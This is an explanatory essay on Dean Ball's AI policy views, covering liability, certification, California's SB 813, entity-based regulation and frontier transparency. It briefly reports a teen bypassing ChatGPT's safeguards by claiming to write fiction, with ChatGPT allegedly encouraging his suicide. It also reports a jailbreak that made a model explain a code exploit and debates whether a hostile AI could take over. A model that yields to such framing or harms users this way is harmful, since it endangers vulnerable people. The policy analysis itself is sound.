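One advantage of controlling computing power is that chips are physical objects, so they are much easier to track than software. Ball thinks the export controls slowed China down but encouraged it to build its own chip industry. The US government doesn't want to deny chips to American companies, so domestic controls would require it to monitor how the chips are used. Ball thinks a monitoring device in every AI chip would be, at best, a government-mandated security vulnerability. He sees no path to an international body while the United States and China are rivals, and he suspects that enforcing its limits would require global surveillance of how people use AI. He expects private certifiers to work across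 borders more easily than governments do.

### The case against lawsuits

Tort law gets much closer attention, because it probably already applies to AI developers. Ball feared it enough that, writing in Hyperdimensional in early 2025, he considered accepting a single regulator like the Food and Drug Administration in exchange for protection from tort liability.

Ball's main argument is an analogy between AI and electricity, telephones and railroads. A power company must pay, often regardless of fault, when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Ball wants AI developers to be liable for their own operations in the same way, and users to be liable for theirs. He admits that many of these older industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. That history supports trading liability for oversight, as he proposes, but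 a power company cannot decline the oversight, whereas an AI developer could under his proposal.

He also tells a fable about a world where humans never developed reason. Someone finds a spring whose water gives full human intelligence to anyone who drinks it, and starts selling the water. If the seller had to pay for everything the drinkers then did, nobody would stay in the business for long. This is a weaker argument against negligence liability than Ball wants, because a negligent seller pays only for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Ball replies that courts judge care partly by which harms the defendant could have foreseen, and that it is hard to name a harm that a seller of intelligence could not foresee.

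Ball cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, with lawyers and administration taking the rest. The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, a federal alternative to suing vaccine makers, delivers about 85 percent. The comparison is awkward for Ball because his scheme, unlike the vaccine program, has no money to pay victims. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to defraud someone, the victim would get nothing from a developer that had been only ordinarily negligent, which is worse than getting half an award. Certification would have to prevent a good deal of harm to make up for that lost compensation.

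His remaining complaints concern how courts work in practice:

- Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they create few precedents to guide anyone else.
- Plaintiffs go after the defendant with the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and Ball thinks its victims would find Anthropic much the easiest to sue, however little it had contributed to the harm.
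- A developer that discovers an unlikely but terrible danger has a reason to keep quiet, so that it can later tell a court that nobody could have foreseen it.
- A closed model can always carry more safeguards than an open-weight one, so a court might treat any open release as careless.

Fathom adds that jurors may have to decide what was reasonable ten years earlier, by which time companies will learn little from the verdict. Ramakrishnan, the Yale professor who defends negligence liability, wants courts to expand the duty of care, according to the abstract in The ALI Adviser, and thinks negligence can cover internal deployments, poor security for model weights and open releases.

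Leicht's third objection is that Ball's pessimism about the courts undermines his own proposal. If lawsuits are as ruinous as Ball says, developers have no real choice about joining, and his market test means little. The scheme would also need liability law to stay bad, because improving it would remove the reason to join, and inventors of other technologies would meanwhile remain subject to the bad law. A legislature could improve tort law and still offer certificates to companies that wanted more certainty, but each improvement would make the certificate less valuable.

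### Ball's kinder view of the common law

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. Ball called the suit "the tort system working as designed" in Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*. He thought sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to please its user, was one of the main issues underlying the case, and he pointed out that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the Colorado and California bills mentioned it. He wrote that legislators and researchers, himself included, had focused on hypothetical dangers, while a court would have to deal with one that had allegedly killed someone.

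Ball stood by his earlier criticisms and still believed that unchecked lawsuits could crush the American AI industry. But he now wanted a statute to guide judges in applying tort law to AI, which he said would not be a liability shield.

His later essay for Big Think is even more favorable to the common law, which he calls "well-suited" to AI in the near to medium term. He writes that in the railroad era, courts in Northern states made landowners build the fences that kept livestock off the tracks, although most precedents would have required the railroads to build them. He thinks courts could accommodate AI similarly, and might even find a doctor negligent for ignoring a diagnostic tool that outperforms people. His main reservation is about catastrophes such as pandemics, where the damages would be many times what the company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would be a much weaker deterrent.

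The better courts handle AI lawsuits, the less a developer gains from a certificate, and the fewer developers will submit to audits to get one. Private certifiers would be most useful for preventing catastrophes, which Ball trusts courts least to handle. But he offers developers protection from lawsuits as the reward for joining, and he says lawsuits do little to motivate companies to prevent catastrophes.

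The Raine case also shows that the 2025 paper leaves unclear what counts as misuse. According to the complaint, Adam Raine often got around ChatGPT's safeguards by saying he was writing fiction. If that counts as misuse, a certificate could have blocked his parents' negligence claim unless they proved something worse, such as recklessness. Their claim under California's unfair competition statute would have survived either way. Ball wrote that he did not have this kind of case in mind when he criticized the tort system.

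### SB 813 in California

Fathom sponsored SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, while Ball was a Fathom fellow. Ball wrote at the time that he had not written, edited or reviewed any draft bill and had played no part in political efforts on legislation.

The March 2025 text was more generous to companies than his paper. It required California's attorney general to designate private certifiers, and it gave defendants a complete defense against claims for injury or property damage caused by a certified model, unless their misconduct was intentional. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analysis gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. In that example, the pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. Ball's version would not produce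 that result, because it protects only developers, excludes reckless ones, and does not cover self-driving cars.

The committee also disliked how certifiers would be supervised, because they would audit their own independence and the attorney general could not change their plans. Fathom told the committee that it was one of probably only a handful of organizations qualified to become certifiers. Business groups and trial lawyers both opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the shield was unnecessary because a company that met good private standards could already cite that in its defense in court.

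McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. Ball had been willing to accept this substitute.

By the summer of 2026 the bill had lost the presumption as well. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysis, prepared for a hearing on July 1, prints a text with neither an immunity nor a presumption. An amendment printed there makes an audit under the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, which is roughly what the Consumer Attorneys had said the law already allowed. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7, and the governor signed the bill into law on September 9, 2026. Unless legislators restored some protection in the ten weeks after the hearing, a developer that passes an audit can use it as evidence in court but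 gets no immunity or presumption in its favor.

The July text also shifts the writing of standards to a seven-member state commission, which sets a minimum standard for compliance with California law and an advanced one for systems that go well beyond it. Auditors who can judge whether systems meet the advanced standard can become independent verification organizations (IVOs). A companion bill, AB 1405, would create a register of auditors, and SB 813 takes effect only if AB 1405 does too.

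Private bodies in Ball's scheme compete by writing different standards, whereas California's auditors would mostly compete to apply standards set by the state. Outside experts may, however, submit advanced standards for the commission to consider. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to judge standards for medicine, finance and cybersecurity at once. Ball might have made the same objection to any central regulator.

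Because the advanced assessment would offer no legal protection, developers would seek it mainly for their reputation. Ball had argued in 2025 that this could be a strong motive, because companies selling AI to regulated industries need their customers' trust.

Other legislators have preferred compulsory audits, as in Hadfield and Clark's version. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, a bill that requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The draft Great American AI Act would have had federally licensed IVOs check large developers twice a year.

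OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In June 2026 Anthropic also published a framework that would require developers of advanced AI to engage independent evaluators, who would publish reviews of the developers' risk reports. Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding for the evaluators, which would give them less reason to be lenient with the companies they evaluate.

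## Frontier risk and duties on AI companies

By mid-2026 Ball wanted a federal law requiring the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans. He also wanted licensed auditors to check that the companies followed those plans. He had changed his mind mainly about whether there was enough evidence to legislate. He had never dismissed the danger of a catastrophe, and he still thought AI was very unlikely to wipe out humanity.

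### How dangerous Ball thinks AI is

In June 2024 Ball was more optimistic than the "doomers", people who expect advanced AI to destroy or enslave humanity, but he did not call them wrong. By April 2025 he was arguing that the practices of frontier companies "pose unique risks to society", though he admitted that others would contest this. He also expected that researchers would never perfectly solve the problem of controlling AI but would manage it piecemeal.

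In an interview with Wiblin recorded on September 24, 2025, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. He called the use of AI in bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously", but he worried less about rogue AI than about who would hold power. He said an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be a very big problem and pointed to South Korea, where by his rough figures 30 families own companies responsible for 60 percent of the economy. According to a summary of the interview, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, AI could also reshape society in ways nobody controls, even without any model "going rogue". In his draft statute that fall, he found enough evidence that models could help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology to justify modest rules.

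Ball explained his doubts that AI will cause human extinction most fully in *2023*, a Hyperdimensional essay from early 2026 named after the year he formed his views. He strongly suspects that people will build machines smarter than themselves within a decade. But he argues that intelligence is different from knowledge, and that much knowledge comes only from waiting or experimenting. If rain were about to fall on a dry, mountainous planet, Ball thinks no mind, however brilliant, could work out exactly where every river would run in 50 years in less time than the rivers took to form. Cells and economies are often like this too. Other knowledge is secret, or spread across an organization such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, so that no single employee has all of it. Ball contends that a hostile AI trying to take over the world would face too many of these obstacles to succeed, even if nobody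 had built safeguards into it.

Ball's river example doesn't fully support his argument. Nobody who has seized a country could have predicted its economy 50 years ahead; they only needed to outmaneuver their opponents. An AI that could earn money and run experiments could also get around several of the obstacles Ball describes. A regular reader of his newsletter, replying in *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, considers him one of the more thoughtful writers on AI policy but thinks he gets this question "seriously wrong".

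Much of Ball's policy depends on how bad the worst plausible AI disaster is. If it is a terrible attack that society survives, government can start with modest rules and tighten them as it learns, but it may have no chance to learn from an AI takeover. Ball says he would support banning AI development if he believed a system could master molecular nanotechnology almost overnight, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested. He also accuses the "anti-doom" camp of dismissing almost any risk that sounds exotic, and he expects that some malicious uses of AI may well be catastrophic.

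Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025. Wiblin attributes the change to the new reasoning models, which had impressed Ball. The bills also differed, in that SB 1047 would have let the state sue developers over catastrophes, while SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, which Ball had backed well before the bill.

### The TIME proposal

In October 2024, a few weeks after the governor vetoed SB 1047, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in TIME. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI. The two still disagreed about SB 1047, but they agreed that outsiders knew too little about what AI companies were building to regulate it sensibly or to make an informed decision to leave it alone. They thought a company could build a world-changing system almost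 entirely in secret.

They proposed four measures, which companies could adopt voluntarily or legislators could require:

- A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as its own safety plan defined one. It would not have to explain how it had achieved this, and the federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- It would publish its model specification or a similar document, so that users could distinguish a fault from intended behavior.
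- It would publish its safety cases, meaning its arguments that its models will pursue their intended goals or at least will not cause a catastrophe. It could redact sensitive details, and no regulator would have to approve the arguments.
- Employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection, with the final text of SB 1047 as the starting point.

Like Ball's later draft statute, the first three measures rely heavily on the company's own judgment, so a weak safety case would still satisfy the proposal. Whistleblower protection, which Ball took from a bill he had opposed, is the exception, because an employee could report an extreme risk that the company's plan had overlooked.

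### Why regulate companies instead of models

The TIME article did not say which companies should have these duties. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed that the law instead single out companies, for example by how much they spend on AI research, and regulate their activities as a whole. The Carnegie Endowment published the paper in July 2025, but Ball had written his share before he joined the White House.

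OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was their main evidence against compute thresholds. The model reasons at length before it answers, and it does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer. A threshold based on training does not count the computing power used for this reasoning. Experts disagree about whether o1 would have crossed SB 1047's threshold. The much smaller o1-mini almost certainly would not have, although it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

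Training compute is also getting harder to define. If a developer uses a large model to write practice problems for a small one, a legislature would have to decide whether the large model's compute counts toward the small model's total. It would also have to decide whether a training run that crashes and restarts counts twice. Two states could decide differently, so the same model could be covered in one and not in the other, and companies would have a reason to choose whatever accounting kept their models under the threshold.

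A law could instead apply to any model that showed a dangerous trait, such as a strong tendency to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward companies for not looking for such traits. They also think nobody yet knows how to measure these traits reliably, and they want regulation to help find out how.

Another problem with rules tied to models is deciding what counts as a new model. Ball wrote in the April 2025 paper that companies were already updating their models' weights almost weekly. Requiring a fresh safety report for every update would overwhelm companies with paperwork, but a looser definition could miss an important change. Under entity-based rules, a company could report regularly on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the systems it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to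 bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

Some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign spy might steal a powerful algorithm, or an employee might sabotage an AI company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that has both a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model with that information. Each might pass a safety test alone, but the two could be dangerous together.

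Ball and Ramakrishnan find a precedent in finance. American law regulates drugs mostly one product at a time, because a pill rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. It regulates many financial institutions as institutions, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A widely used AI system is more like the bank, since people keep finding new ways to attack it after release. Ball had already written in April that frontier companies would probably need "macroprudential" governance, a term from financial regulation for protecting the whole system as well as each firm in it. But AI regulators lack the long experience of failures that bank regulators can draw on, so the precedent is more useful for deciding whom to regulate than what to require. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the requirements open, with examples that range from disclosure, to a chief risk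 officer who reports to the board, to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

### The two thresholds compared

The sample statute in their paper covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

A large laboratory that spends $5 billion a year might train a small reasoning model with 10^25 operations, at a cost of $6 million. SB 1047 would not have covered that model, however well it performed, though it might have covered the laboratory's larger ones. The spending threshold covers the laboratory and everything it does, including its security and its internal use of AI. A startup that spends $400 million a year might train one big model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $120 million. SB 1047 would have covered this model, but the spending threshold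 does not cover the startup.

Ball's later draft statute would treat the startup differently because its $1 billion threshold applies over 36 months instead of one year. That averages about $333 million a year, so the startup, at $400 million a year, would cross the threshold in two and a half years.

Ball also argues that a fixed compute threshold eventually covers small firms, because the same number of operations gets cheaper over time. This is a good argument against a rule that counts only operations. Legislators added a $100 million minimum to SB 1047 for this reason, and it would have protected most small firms. But better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations and so stay below the threshold, which the minimum would not have addressed.

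### Small companies with dangerous models

The most obvious objection to a spending threshold is that a company could evade it by splitting into smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be easy to spot. Another danger is regulatory capture, because a regulator that deals with only a handful of powerful companies may come to see things their way. Ball acknowledged in April that any entity-based scheme would have to guard against this.

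Startups are a harder problem. Ball estimated in the April paper that the cost of any given AI capability falls about tenfold within roughly a year. If that continued, a dangerous capability that cost $1 billion to develop would cost $100 million a year later and $10 million a year after that. A law aimed at the biggest spenders would soon miss many of the companies able to build it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no "very good answer" for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They argue the leading companies would still need special rules, because the newest risks would appear first at those companies. They would rather spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, partly using frontier AI, than strictly limit who may own or use powerful models. They think such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

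Ball described to Wiblin how this might work for biological weapons. Companies that synthesize DNA for customers would screen the orders. A determined attacker could split an order into pieces too short for the screening to detect, so disease surveillance would have to catch what the screening missed. He does not expect any one of these defenses to be complete. In the April paper he also suggested that oversight of the frontier would give government a "preview" of what many more people would soon be able to do. But he estimated that the preview might last only a year or two, which is little time to build a national system for detecting new diseases.

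Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a compromise that would cover the startup sooner. A law could regulate the whole company once it has trained at least one model above a compute threshold. This would bring back some of the problems of measuring compute, but they think it could be a sensible intermediate step.

### The government's controls on releases in 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on the military's use of the company's AI, particularly for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Ball discussed the dispute with the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. In a piece titled *2023*, Ball wrote that he had drawn a "firm line in the sand" against some of the government's actions toward the AI industry, and that those actions confirmed many of his old fears. Ball thus sees the state both as a powerful actor that might misuse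 AI and as the body that has to prevent misuse.

That June, President Trump signed an executive order creating what the administration called a voluntary testing program for frontier models. The government then made Anthropic withdraw its newest model, Fable, from public use. According to the law firm Steptoe, the decision was based on a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Ball called the decision "simply cartoonish". At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 approved organizations.

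Ball responded on June 26 with *What Should Be Done*, a list of 35 points that the Foundation for American Innovation also posted. He had already announced his move to OpenAI on a podcast (The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*) but had not started work there. He disclosed this in the post and said he was not speaking for the company, but the policy he was attacking was holding back his future employer's best model. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint, saying such a process should not become the "long-term default". Since 2024, Ball had opposed giving one government body this kind of power.

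Ball's central complaint was that the government had created a licensing system without saying how to get a license. No safety standard existed, and he doubted that the administration had the experts to write a good one soon. Companies earn back much of a model's cost in the few months after release, so each week of delay hurts them. He also argued that developers need many real users to improve their safeguards, and that restricting access would concentrate the technology among people who were already powerful. But when a public release helps developers learn where a safeguard fails, attackers may learn it too. Ball accepted that a cautious release was probably prudent.

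Ball did not think the administration was wrong to worry, but he criticized officials and their allies who had spent the previous year playing down catastrophic risk and treating state transparency laws as a greater threat than catastrophe. He wrote that he wished he had opposed their advice more forcefully inside the White House. A draft executive order that leaked about seven months earlier had called catastrophic risk a "purely speculative suspicion". Ball's own draft statute would have replaced some of the states' transparency requirements with federal ones.

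Instead of release controls, Ball proposed a federal version of the California, New York and Illinois laws that require frontier companies to publish safety frameworks. Outside auditors would check whether companies followed their frameworks. They would also examine how companies use their own models to develop better ones, because he expects that work to use much of their computing power and a published document reveals little about it. The 2025 paper had proposed strictly voluntary certification. Ball was now open to requiring it of companies working at the frontier, though he also listed softer incentives, such as limiting government purchases to certified companies. He described the draft Great American AI Act, which would require independent audits, as very close to what he had in mind.

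Ball himself raised the main objection, that auditors would be checking companies against rules the companies had written. He answered that the companies are currently best placed to write those rules, that there is little time, and that auditors would learn enough on the job to help develop common standards within a few years. That may be the quickest way to start, but until common standards exist, a company with a lax framework could pass every audit. A reader commenting on the post asked whether better auditing could ever settle disagreements about what counts as safe or who has the right to decide. An audit can't settle whether the public should have been content with a company's promises, because it only checks whether the company kept them.

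By Ball's account, the investor Marc Andreessen and others in the industry blamed people like him, who had warned about AI risk, for the government's crackdown. Ball replied that AI's progress had forced the government to act, and that the warnings were meant to prevent this sort of overreaction.

Since Ball joined OpenAI, the company has taken public positions close to his, though they are not necessarily his work. In September 2026, a senior OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind reasoning models. It treats full safety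 cases as a goal to work toward. In 2024, Ball and Kokotajlo had asked companies to publish their safety cases, but they did not propose that training wait for those cases.
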